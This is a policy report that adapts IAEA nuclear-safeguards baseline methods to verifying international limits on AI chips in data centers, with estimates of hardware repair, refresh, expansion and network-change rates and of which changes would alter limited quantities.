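# Hardware turnover in data centers and the verification of limits on AI computing capacity

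## How nuclear inspectors use a baseline

A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers on which companies store data and run software. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) fill theirs with AI chips, which are processors specialized for training and running AI models. The number and speed of these chips largely determine how much computing a developer can put into a model. States that wanted to restrain advanced AI by agreement could therefore limit computing capacity, for example by capping the total performance of the AI chips in each country or the number of chips that work together in one cluster. They would also need a way to check that every party kept to the limit, which arms control specialists call verification.

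For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. At each site, its inspectors establish a baseline, a verified record of the facility at one date. On later visits they compare the facility with that record and ask about every difference. This method would be harder to apply to a data center, where technicians routinely replace failed parts, retire old servers, add racks (the tall frames that hold servers) and rewire the network. An inspector who came back after a year would find many differences, most of them innocent, and would have to pick out the few that add capacity an agreement would limit.

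No agreement that limits computing capacity is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They later set the date for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). According to the US treasury secretary, their presidents agreed in Shenzhen earlier in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. That understanding does not cover hardware, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it.

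### Building the record

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A state accepts them in an agreement with the agency, usually based on a model text known as INFCIRC/153, and appoints a national authority to deal with the inspectors. The operator, the company or institute that runs the plant, works with both. The *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (IAEA, 2014) explains how the three cooperate in practice. The guide has no legal force, but it is useful here because it describes the work in detail, down to the drawings, cameras and walls.

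That work begins before construction. Once a state decides to build a nuclear facility, it sends the agency preliminary design information, then adds detail while contractors are still preparing the site and laying roads and utilities. The operator fills in a standard form, the design information questionnaire, and attaches plans, drawings, process maps and equipment specifications.

Analysts then study what the state has sent, which the agency calls design information examination. They use it to plan the plant's safeguards: where cameras and seals should go, which points inspectors will visit routinely, what records the operator must keep and when the operator must take stock of its nuclear material. The agency and the state write the result into a Facility Attachment, an annex to the state's agreement that governs inspection at that one plant. Negotiators can start from model attachments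 for common types of facility, such as research reactors, power reactors and fuel fabrication plants.

Examination can be laborious. For one large plant designed to process nuclear material in bulk (for example, as powder or liquid rather than sealed fuel rods), the agency's experts drew their own engineering and process diagrams from the operator's documents. They then reviewed the diagrams in meetings with the plant's engineers, including the blending engineer when they discussed blending. Checking a new plant of this kind may take several years.

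Early talks also save money. If the agency and the operator agree on camera positions and cable conduits while the building is still being designed, nobody has to cut into finished walls later.

Inspectors then check that the operator has built the facility, and runs it, as declared. This step is called design information verification (DIV). The first visit comes early in construction, long before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can see features that concrete will later hide. They may photograph the empty forms before builders pour it. On later visits they walk through the building with detailed plans, measure rooms, and look for features that the drawings omit. They use the volume of vessels and the size of piping connections to work out how much material the plant could hold and process. They also trace the routes by which someone could carry material out, including large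 ventilation ducts and maintenance hatches. They may seal a room that radiation will later make inaccessible. If a wall will hide a piece of equipment, they may inspect it at the supplier before it is installed.

Inspectors also assess whether the operator could produce undeclared nuclear material in the plant without being detected, because a plant that matches its drawings can still be misused. This assessment shapes the safeguards as much as the drawings do.

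The baseline record consists of the completed questionnaire, the drawings (the IAEA advises noting their version numbers), and the inspectors' measurements, photographs and notes. Operators can keep sensitive drawings and photographs at the plant under IAEA seal instead of sending them to Vienna, and inspectors take them out for the next comparison. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to protect industrial secrets and disturb the plant as little as possible, and sealed storage on site is one way to meet these obligations. The same arrangement would suit data centers, whose operators have commercial and security reasons to keep their layouts private.

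For each facility, the agency draws up an essential equipment list, which covers the equipment and systems that determine whether the plant can run, how much it can process and how much nuclear material it can hold. Analysts ask whether an item is essential to the main process, whether the operator could easily buy another, how hard it would be to modify or reinstall, and whether inspectors would easily notice such a change. The state has to tell the agency before anything on the list changes. The agency uses the list chiefly to decide when a plant counts as decommissioned. For that, the operator must have removed or disabled every item on the list, and all nuclear material must have left.

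An AI chip is an odd case under those questions. Nothing in a data center matters more to its computing capacity, yet a technician can easily replace a chip, and the room may look the same afterwards. The method relies on important equipment also being hard to replace, as a reactor vessel is.

### Coming back

Inspectors typically repeat the verification once a year, often in the same visit as the annual check of nuclear material. They confirm that the design information is still correct and that the operator has made no undeclared modification, and they try to resolve any issues left from the last visit. When a state announces a change to a plant, they may visit before, during or right after the work, depending on the change. They have the right to return until the agency has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned.

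The agency tells the state what each visit will cover, though it cannot always name in advance the exact rooms inspectors will need to see. For DIV, inspectors may enter places that hold no nuclear material, such as control rooms and storage rooms.

When something does not match the baseline, such as a flask in an unexpected place (the IAEA's example), the inspector has to ask the operator or the national authority why it is there, preferably during the visit, otherwise afterwards. The inspector is not yet accusing anyone. This is a sensible way to treat differences as long as there are few of them. For each one, an inspector has to ask a question, the operator has to find the answer, and somebody has to judge whether the answer is good enough, so the work grows with the number of differences whether or not any of them matters.

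### Sites that do not stand still

The method works even though nuclear plants change, sometimes in messy ways, as the IAEA's own cases show.

At one site the operator wanted to enlarge a store for spent fuel, which is used reactor fuel kept under water in ponds. The state sent the agency drawings, a timeline and the estimated new capacity in advance. From these the agency saw that contractors would open up a building protected by its cameras and seals while fuel remained in the existing ponds. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had added an opening through which fuel could leave. A temporary wall between the old part and the building site solved most of this problem. Contractors had to cover one pond during the work, so inspectors first confirmed that it held no fuel. While the wall went up, the agency used its cameras to confirm that no nuclear material moved in or out.

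The building work then interfered with monitoring. Contractors removed the old ventilation tubing to fit a larger system, and a crane beside the temporary wall blocked the cameras' view. Inspectors instead checked the store's dimensions against the design information to make sure that the routes fuel could take had not changed. When the new ponds were ready and the temporary wall came down, they walked through the enlarged building, checked the new walls for openings, reassessed every camera view and had a wider lens fitted. Regular verification visits continued throughout.

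So inspectors can keep a baseline usable through a major rebuild. At the spent-fuel store, two conditions made the differences manageable. The work was a single project whose timeline the inspectors had seen beforehand, and they only had to determine whether fuel could get out, which most of the building work did not affect. An operator that replaced servers every week could meet the first condition only by continually telling inspectors about its plans. Whether the second condition is met depends on what an agreement limits.

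### Comparing one scan with another

For most of the history of safeguards, inspectors checked a plant against its baseline using blueprints, their own eyes and simple hand-held instruments. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, a conference paper by Jung, Lebrun and other staff of the IAEA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes newer tools. Its latest references date from 2009, and most of it concerns a 3D laser system that the research centre had been developing since a first prototype in 2002.

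A laser scanner measures the distance to the surfaces around it, and software combines the measurements into a three-dimensional model of the room. Inspectors begin by making a reference model under the best conditions they can arrange, with high resolution, little measurement noise, and scans from several positions to capture surfaces hidden behind objects. They check this model against the operator's computer design files or engineering drawings. Where no design file exists, they can still use the model to measure pipe diameters, container heights and hard-to-measure distances.

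Inspectors can scan again at any later date, from a different position and even with a different make of scanner. The software aligns the two models and computes a displacement map, which gives the distance d of each element of the new scan from the reference model. The inspector chooses a threshold t, and the software marks in colour every place where d > t and can log its position and extent. The inspector must then explain the marked places.

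No value of t separates innocent changes from suspicious ones, because the software measures only how far a surface has moved. With a small t, a chair that someone has pushed aside counts as a difference, while with a large t an inspector may miss a new pipe beside an old one.

Jung and colleagues claim that the system achieves millimetre accuracy within a few minutes and can detect any structural change, even a minor one. They report its use at a Japanese facility and trials at large storage areas, but give no rates of missed changes or false alarms. Two of them worked for the institute that built the system. Their claim about accuracy is easier to accept than their claim that the system can detect any change.

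A laser also cannot detect anything beneath a surface, so the agency uses other instruments as well. Ground-penetrating radar finds cavities and buried objects at depths of up to 15 metres in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre in wet clay. Infrared cameras detect warm pipes, in some cases through walls. Portable X-ray fluorescence devices, which irradiate a sample and measure the X-rays it emits, identify most types of alloy in seconds but are less exact about the proportions of the metals. In one trial, the measured copper content of a reference alloy was 63.7 percent, when the actual figure was 59 percent.

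A laser scan of a server hall would immediately reveal a new row of racks. Because the scanner detects changes in geometry, it would miss faster chips installed in enclosures of the same shape, even though they could increase computing capacity a good deal.

### Onkalo

Among nuclear sites, a baseline is hardest to apply to one that has no finished state to record, such as a geological repository. A repository is a set of deep tunnels for the permanent disposal of spent fuel. Its shape and capacity change continuously because casting, construction and the backfilling of tunnels go on while it operates, so the IAEA concludes that inspectors have to verify its design frequently.

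Onkalo, Finland's repository, has been the test site for laser scanning. Jung and colleagues cite a 2008 conference paper on modelling it by laser, and verification by laser scanning began there in 2014. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. After excavators finish a section of tunnel, inspectors verify it for the first time using a high-precision scanner on a fixed stand, then add the section to a 3D model. For later checks, they scan while moving with a mobile scanner and compare the results with the model.

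Inspectors make a slow, precise first record of each section, then use quicker mobile scans that only have to show whether the section has changed. Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues judge that the mobile scans detect changes efficiently, and ten years of work produced a complete 3D model. However, they work for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's energy directorate and the IAEA, which developed and use the method. Their account shows that inspectors found the method workable in a real excavation, but not how well it would detect a tunnel that an operator was determined to hide.

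Two lessons seem to carry over to data centers. A baseline can be a series of dated, verified additions instead of a single record of a finished plant. Inspectors should first check a new part during the short period when they can see all of it, as they do when they photograph concrete forms before the pour. For a server, that period might be the delivery or the installation.

The analogy with data centers has a serious limit. Excavating a new tunnel section leaves the earlier ones in place, so inspectors can still check those sections against last year's model, at least until workers backfill them. When an operator replaces working servers with a newer generation, the hardware in the baseline leaves the building, so even an accurate baseline no longer describes the hardware in use.

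### The plant and the material

Inspectors also track the nuclear material inside the plant, using a different method from the one they use to check its design.

Fresh fuel arrives at a plant, spends years in a reactor, goes to a pond and eventually leaves the site. The operator keeps accounts of this material, and nobody demands a reason each time a fuel rod has moved since the previous year. While examining the plant's design, the IAEA divides the plant into material balance areas, for which the operator accounts separately, and picks key measurement points where it can determine the quantity of material. The national authority reports to the IAEA in agreed formats. At intervals the operator counts or measures everything it holds, and inspectors verify the result against the quantity expected from the books, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus whatever has left.

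Under this method, a gap between the books and the count needs an explanation, but recorded movements do not, however many there are. If an unusual incident suggests that material has or may have gone missing, the state must send the agency a special report.

Inspectors' access rights differ accordingly. On a routine inspection, they have access only to the strategic points named in the Facility Attachment and to the accounting and operating records. The agency usually announces these inspections a week ahead, though some facilities get a day's notice or less, or none. DIV gives inspectors access to far more of the building, but typically only once a year. Safeguards thus combine broad, infrequent checks of the facility's design, which changes slowly, with narrower checks of its nuclear material inventory, which changes constantly and can be inspected on shorter notice if needed.

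Servers are the closer parallel to nuclear material. An AI chip arrives at a data center, works there for some years, may move between racks, and leaves when it fails or is replaced by a newer model. The useful questions are whether the operator recorded its arrival and departure and whether the chips in the building match the record, not why a chip is no longer where it was last year. Chips should be easier to account for than some nuclear material because they are separate objects that an inspector can count. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid has to measure it, and every measurement has an error.

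The building that houses the servers is still comparable to a nuclear plant, and the older method suits it. Halls, transformers and cooling systems change more slowly than the servers, and inspectors could measure them much as they now estimate a nuclear plant's capacity from the volume of its vessels. From these measurements, inspectors could work out roughly how many chips of a given type the site could power and cool at once, however often the operator replaced them, but they could not identify individual chips.

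## What changes inside a data center, and how fast

The number of differences an inspector would find after a year depends on how often technicians work on the hardware, and why. Repair, refresh (replacing working servers with a newer generation), expansion, and changes to the network that connects the chips account for nearly all routine hardware turnover, and they happen at very different rates. Researchers have measured failures in some detail, but the other kinds of turnover much less.

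### Repair

Most large AI clusters use chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), typically eight to a server. During training, thousands of GPUs have to stay synchronized, so a fault in one can halt the rest. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or nearly eight a day.

Counting interruptions per 1,000 servers per day makes it easier to compare clusters of different sizes. At eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured 6.5 and 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day over 11 months in two Meta research clusters with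 a combined 24,000 older GPUs. Lablup, which makes software for running such clusters, reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a rate of 4.9.

These teams define a failure differently, yet all their results lie between two and seven. A site with 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, could therefore expect roughly 30 to 80 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues' estimate for that scale, one every 18 minutes, is at the top of the range. The rate can also vary widely over time. In one of the research clusters, the monthly average rose from about 2.5 to about 17.5 within a year, at one point because a handful of servers had bad network links. A new automatic check could also raise the measured rate by catching faults that previously went uncounted.

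Most of these events would leave nothing for an inspector to see. When a GPU reports an error, software takes its server out of use, and the job restarts from its last saved state, often on a spare server. Staff or automated tools then try the simplest remedy. Lablup lists the error codes seen on its cluster with the remedy Nvidia prescribes for each. Some memory faults require only a restart of the program, errors on the links between GPUs require a reset, and a GPU that has dropped off its server's internal connection requires a reboot. Nvidia does not prescribe replacement for any code on the list. Kokolis and colleagues likewise distinguish transient faults from permanent ones, which require a vendor to repair or replace the part.

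An interruption that engineers blame on hardware may not require replacing a part. Salpekar and colleagues class 78 percent of their interruptions as hardware-related, but some of those came from a firmware bug that locked storage drives, and rebooting usually fixed the faults in the operating system's core. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance sorted the maintenance tickets of a cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware accounted for 41 percent, software for 46 percent, and power, cooling and other facility problems for 13 percent.

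The gap between errors and replacements was widest at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) examined 855 days of logs and found 63,253 errors on 848 GPUs. About 61 percent were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those. GPUs of this generation can also repair some memory faults by replacing a damaged row of memory with a spare. Uncorrectable memory errors hit six GPUs, and row repair failed on four. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these GPUs, at most ten in more than two years, or about 0.5 percent a year. Staff may have replaced others for different faults, so this rate is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

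#### The 9 percent figure

Discussions of AI hardware often quote a much higher failure rate, about 9 percent of GPUs a year. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, a post on a legal blog, credits it to the technology site Tom's Hardware, which extrapolated it from the Llama 3 run. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Of the 419 interruptions, Meta traced 148 to GPUs, including the links between them, and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Scaled up to a year, this gives

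(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.091.

The figure is therefore a rate of interruptions. It would equal the replacement rate only if Meta had replaced one GPU after each of those 220 events. Many such faults end with a reset, and one bad machine can interrupt a job repeatedly. In the later Meta job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. Staff also replace GPUs that never stopped a job, for example after a routine check, and the figure misses those replacements. The blog's figure of 27 percent over three years is the same number multiplied by three, so it has both problems.

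#### Counting the parts that left

Direct counts of replaced parts are scarce. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model Nvidia released in 2018, and logged every incident for a year. Resets resolved 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight each required a new part: five CPUs (general-purpose processors), two network cards and one GPU. The team reports an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent, which is all eight parts divided by the number of GPUs. For GPUs alone, the rate was 0.8 percent. One failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the team had stress-tested the GPUs and discarded weak ones beforehand.

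According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported much higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2 to 5 percent a month, and many failures needed vendor repair. If those rates are for servers, a year's failures would equal a quarter to more than half of the servers, though a repaired server may not have received a new GPU.

The longest public record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that Titan's 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and derives a loss of 30 percent a year from that figure. That seems too high as a replacement rate. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that the Titan records cover more than 30,000 GPUs. If 30,000 GPUs filled 18,688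 places for almost seven years, each stayed about four years on average, and at least 11,000 of them were replacements, which is about 9 percent of the places a year.

The match with the Llama 3 figure is a coincidence. Many Titan GPUs had failing resistors, and some replacements were part of coordinated warranty campaigns. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026), a study of when Titan's operators chose to replace a GPU, leaves out those episodes because they do not reflect ordinary decisions. The study draws on logs in which Oak Ridge recorded the installation, failure and removal of individual GPUs, with serial numbers and locations. The logs also show GPUs that technicians moved to fill gaps elsewhere. An operator who kept such logs for maintenance would already have most of the data needed for a register.

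Ordinary GPU replacement is therefore probably between half a percent and several percent a year, with bursts when a batch is defective. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, half a percent would mean one or two replacements a day, and Titan's 9 percent would mean about 25. Companies could narrow this range if they wanted to. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta tracks the rates of hardware swaps and training failures separately for its Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

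Failures are also more common early in a system's life. At Delta, most of the serious memory faults appeared while staff were still testing the system. On the new type of hardware that *SIGMA* (2025) covers, the share of AI chips available for work rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last. A newly filled hall would thus need more repairs than an established one during its first months, when inspectors would be trying to record its baseline.

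Operators keep spares to cover all this. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in training, Cao and colleagues kept 10 percent extra GPUs, and Cui and colleagues calculate that large jobs would need spares equal to 5 to 20 percent of the GPUs they use. A baseline that counted only the chips in use would leave out the spares.

Operators could seldom tell a verifier about a repair more than a day or two in advance. Sun and colleagues trained software to predict four types of GPU fault from temperature, power and error readings. For the faults it caught, the median warning was 17 to 36 hours, depending on the type. It missed between 20 and 67 percent of the faults, and between a third and nearly four fifths of its alarms were false.

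### Refresh

Repair usually leaves a data center with the same hardware, while a refresh replaces working servers, often all of those in a rack or hall, with faster ones. Cao and colleagues list the peak speeds of four successive Nvidia generations, and each is two to three times as fast as the one before. A refresh can therefore raise capacity considerably even if the number of chips stays the same.

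People often judge how long servers last from company accounts, because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. According to *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*, which draws on press reports of the companies' disclosures, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) assumed six years for servers in 2025, Meta five and a half and Amazon five. In 2020 the same companies had assumed three to four. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, so a company that bought GPUs at launch and kept them for six years would see two or three newer generations in that time.

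A server's accounting life is a poor guide to when it leaves the data center. Companies estimate this life for a whole class of equipment, and the estimate affects reported profit. When Microsoft lengthened its servers' accounting life from four years to six in 2022, the change reduced its estimated depreciation for the next fiscal year by $3.7 billion. Amazon shortened its estimate in January 2025, citing the shorter life of AI equipment. For tax purposes, US law treats computers as five-year property, but since 2025 owners can deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment in the first year. A company could therefore deduct a server's cost in one year for tax, depreciate it over six years in its accounts, and remove it after three years or eight.

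Evidence of actual removals is thin and mixed. Cao and colleagues put the typical period from delivery to removal at about three years, in line with warranties, but they describe this as general practice, not a measurement. The legal blog relays a report that A100s acquired in 2020 by CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, were still fully booked for running models rather than training them. Old chips can stay in use for years by moving to lighter work, in the same hall or another one.

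Wear does not seem to force a quick refresh. The blog repeats a claim by an unnamed Google engineer that GPUs at high utilization last one to three years. At Delta, where GPUs were busy about half the time, only a handful had serious memory faults in more than two years. The V100s in the second-hand cluster had typically served a full term in a commercial data center, then ran for another year with one failure among 128. Neither result disproves the claim, because the V100s were a favourable sample that had survived a stress test, and Delta's GPUs had a lighter load than those in a training cluster would. But together the results make it hard to believe that most GPUs wear out within three years.

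Operators remove working GPUs chiefly because newer ones do more with the same space and electricity. Resale prices give a rough idea of how long old chips remain worth having. Cao and colleagues fit second-hand prices to the curve

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price and t the number of months since release. The constant τ sets the time scale, and β > 1 means that the price falls slowly at first and then faster. For the V100 they find τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43, and for the A100 τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. On these curves the V100 had lost half its launch price after about three and a half years, but the A100 only after nearly five. The price data begin three to four years after release, so the early part of each curve is guesswork, but the difference between the two models is a warning against assuming a fixed refresh cycle. Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rearchitecting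 Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, treat the timing of a refresh as one of the choices a cloud company can optimize, along with the design of the building and the way it runs the servers.

If chips stay for L years and the fleet does not grow, an operator replaces a share 1/L of them each year, or 33 percent for L = 3 and 17 percent for L = 6. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, refresh would replace 17,000 to 33,000 a year, roughly two to four times as many as repair would even at Titan's rate. The yearly average is misleading for a single hall, because servers that arrived together will probably leave together. An annual inspection might find almost nothing changed for several years and then find nearly every server new.

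### Expansion

A large site can start work long before it is finished. Builders put up the first hall, and contractors install a substation, backup generators and cooling. Once the hall also has a network connection, technicians can fill it with racks while builders work on the next one. Meta's network design suits this approach. Salpekar and colleagues describe buildings that each contain several "AI Zones" (groups of racks that share a layer of switches) and a network to which Meta can add buildings over time. Meta can therefore expand the site by a rack, a zone or a building.

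Much of the outdoor work is visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts can follow it over months or years by comparing images of the halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment. Images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, were inconsistent with commercial announcements, so a verifier should not rely on a company's published timetable. Satellite images do not show the chips, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips and the power they draw are difficult to work out from above. The months between when a hall is completed and when its last rack arrives are therefore hard to follow from outside.

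Dated examples of growth suggest the pace, though in less detail than a hall-by-hall schedule would. Meta took about a year and a half to bring its research clusters into service, which Kokolis and colleagues consider short and attribute to standard equipment and a simple design. By 2024, staff at Delta were preparing 320 newer GPUs for service alongside the 848 older ones, which would increase the number of GPUs by 38 percent and total computing speed by more.

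In 2023, IBM roughly doubled its Vela cluster within the same space. Vela had opened in 2022 with three GPU servers in each rack. Each server could draw up to 6 kilowatts, and with three to a rack IBM kept a full backup for the power supply. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), engineers then found by testing that they could safely allocate more power to each rack than this cautious design allowed, and they increased the number of servers to six a rack.

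This complicates inferring the number of chips from a building's power supply. An inspector who had worked out Vela's limit from IBM's original safety margin would have been wrong by a factor of two a year later, although neither the floor area nor the number of racks had to change. The baseline for such a site would need to record the physical limits of the power and cooling equipment and the operator's current safety margins.

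### The network

If an agreement limited the number of chips that work together, changes to the network could matter as much as new chips. Most network changes are repairs, and replacing a broken cable leaves the same chips connected as before. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where each month 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail (about six in 10,000), and 0.051 percent of those switches have a critical error or crash. These rates cover only faults. Rates for planned recabling, in which an operator connects the chips in a new pattern, are harder to find.

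Planned recabling can have large effects. In Meta's design, one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones and the buildings. Messages between racks in the same zone take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, those between zones 15 times, and those between buildings 30 times. Connections therefore slow down in steps, with no natural point at which a cluster ends. Salpekar and colleagues could run a training method across buildings on about 98,000 GPUs by keeping the most time-sensitive traffic inside one building. An operator with two finished buildings could join them into one cluster by linking their top layers of switches, and the server halls would look the same as before.

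Software can also change the connections without recabling. In the simplest case, which happens every day, an operator chooses which servers a job may use. Over 73 days, Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded suspect servers from large jobs while leaving them in their racks. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

Optical circuit switches take this further. A conventional switch reads and forwards each packet of data, while an optical circuit switch passes the light itself from one fiber to another, and the operator can change which fibers it joins. *TPU v4* (2023) describes a version that Google uses to link racks of its own AI chips, called TPUs. It uses tiny movable mirrors and changes a connection within milliseconds. Copper cables connect the 64 TPUs in each rack as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and fibers run from the racks to the optical switches. By resetting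 the mirrors, the operator can join racks into a larger machine or leave out a failed rack. Google could in principle run 64 racks as a single machine of 4,096 chips in the morning and as 64 separate machines in the afternoon.

*COUDER* (2020), a proposed method for managing such networks, separates the physical topology (the fixed fibers) from the logical topology (the connections the switches currently make). An inspector can photograph the fibers a year after the baseline was recorded and find no difference, even if the operator has changed the logical topology thousands of times. The photographs would still be useful because the switches can only join racks whose fibers reach them. The baseline could therefore record the largest machine that the fixed cabling allows, whatever the switch settings on the day of the visit.

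### The streams side by side

The table gives the rates from the studies above. The refresh shares are calculated from assumed lifetimes, and the examples of expansion are single cases.

| Stream | Typical rate | Unit replaced or added | Does capacity change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 to 7 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, but probably only 0.5 to several percent of GPUs replaced a year, with bursts | Chip, tray (a server that slides out of its rack), or a smaller part such as a CPU or network card | No, if the replacement is like for like |
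| Refresh | Every 3 to 6 years or so, equal to 17 to 33 percent of chips a year, but in large batches | Rack or hall | Yes, usually upward, even with the same number of chips |
| Expansion | Irregular; Vela doubled in about a year, and Meta's research clusters took a year and a half to build | Rack, hall or building | Yes |
| Network: repairs | About 0.05 to 0.06 percent of links and of switches a month | Cable or switch | No |
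| Network: planned changes | No measured rate for recabling; optical switches can change connections in milliseconds | Cable or switch, or no hardware at all | Total computing power stays the same, but the number of closely connected chips can change |

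## Which changes add capacity that a treaty would limit

At the spent-fuel store, inspectors could ignore most of the building work because it did not affect whether fuel could leave. An inspector in a data center could also ignore most differences, but which ones depends on what the agreement limits. A hall of new servers does not matter under a limit on the number of chips if that number stays the same, but it could be the most important difference on the site under a limit on computing power.

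*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by agreement. Four set numerical thresholds, and all four limit the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Their outright bans start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on the proposal. Three of the four also set thresholds for hardware, ranging from 16 H100-equivalents to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

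Under a limit on training runs, hardware matters because it determines how long a forbidden run would take. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each performing about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 8-bit number format, and a training run achieves half that speed. The site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 117 days. With 9 percent more capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP about a quarter of an hour sooner and 10²⁷ FLOP about ten days sooner. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the growth of such a site hardly matters because the operator could already exceed the limit within hours, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Growth matters more under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and most when the agreement limits the hardware directly.

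### What a limit could count

The simplest limit would be on the number of AI chips. Inspectors can count chips, and neither repair nor recabling changes the total. But the count is a poor measure of a site's computing power. According to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, and the H100 performs 989 trillion. An operator who replaced every A100 with an H100 would more than triple the site's computing power without changing the number of chips.

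Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) defines the unit as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper includes a full draft agreement and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, instead uses 8-bit operations in its *AI Chip Sales* database because AI companies now widely use that format. By Epoch's measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

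The choice of number format can change the ratio between two chips' performance, so an operator close to a limit would prefer the format in which its chips score lowest. US export controls reduce this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, a figure Scher and colleagues include in their definition. Negotiators would still have to agree on one table of values and a rule for adding new chips.

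Computing power also leaves out memory, which determines how large a model a group of chips can hold. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200's memory is larger and faster, so it runs trained models better. The H100 holds 80 gigabytes and the H200 141, according to an Nvidia data sheet cited in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025). An operator who replaced each H100 with an H200 would increase the site's memory by about three quarters, but its capacity in H100-equivalents would not change. Scher and colleagues therefore apply their threshold to memory as well as computing power, though they consider operations per second the more important measure.

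An agreement could also limit how many chips work closely together, or how much data can pass between groups of them. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under such a rule, two buildings that were each below the computing threshold could exceed it together once technicians linked them.

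How much the connections between chips matter depends on whether developers can train a large model across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could secretly spread a large run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that such training would lose little efficiency. If they are right, the largest closely connected set of chips at one site is a poor measure of what a state could train, and verifiers should add up the capacity of all its sites. Meta's experience suggests a less extreme case. Its engineers could train across buildings, but they kept the most time-sensitive traffic inside one. A limit on connected chips would therefore slow down a violator but might not stop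 it.

Power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside the server halls, because utilities already meter it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Ansari calls power a coarse proxy because other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look similar. He found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. A meter measures what the site draws on a given day, which may be much less than its electrical equipment could supply.

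The table shows which kinds of turnover would change each quantity.

| Quantity limited | Repair | Refresh | Expansion | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No change | Up, down or unchanged | Up | No change |
| H100-equivalents | No change if the model is the same | Usually up | Up | No change |
| Memory | No change if the model is the same | Usually up | Up | No change |
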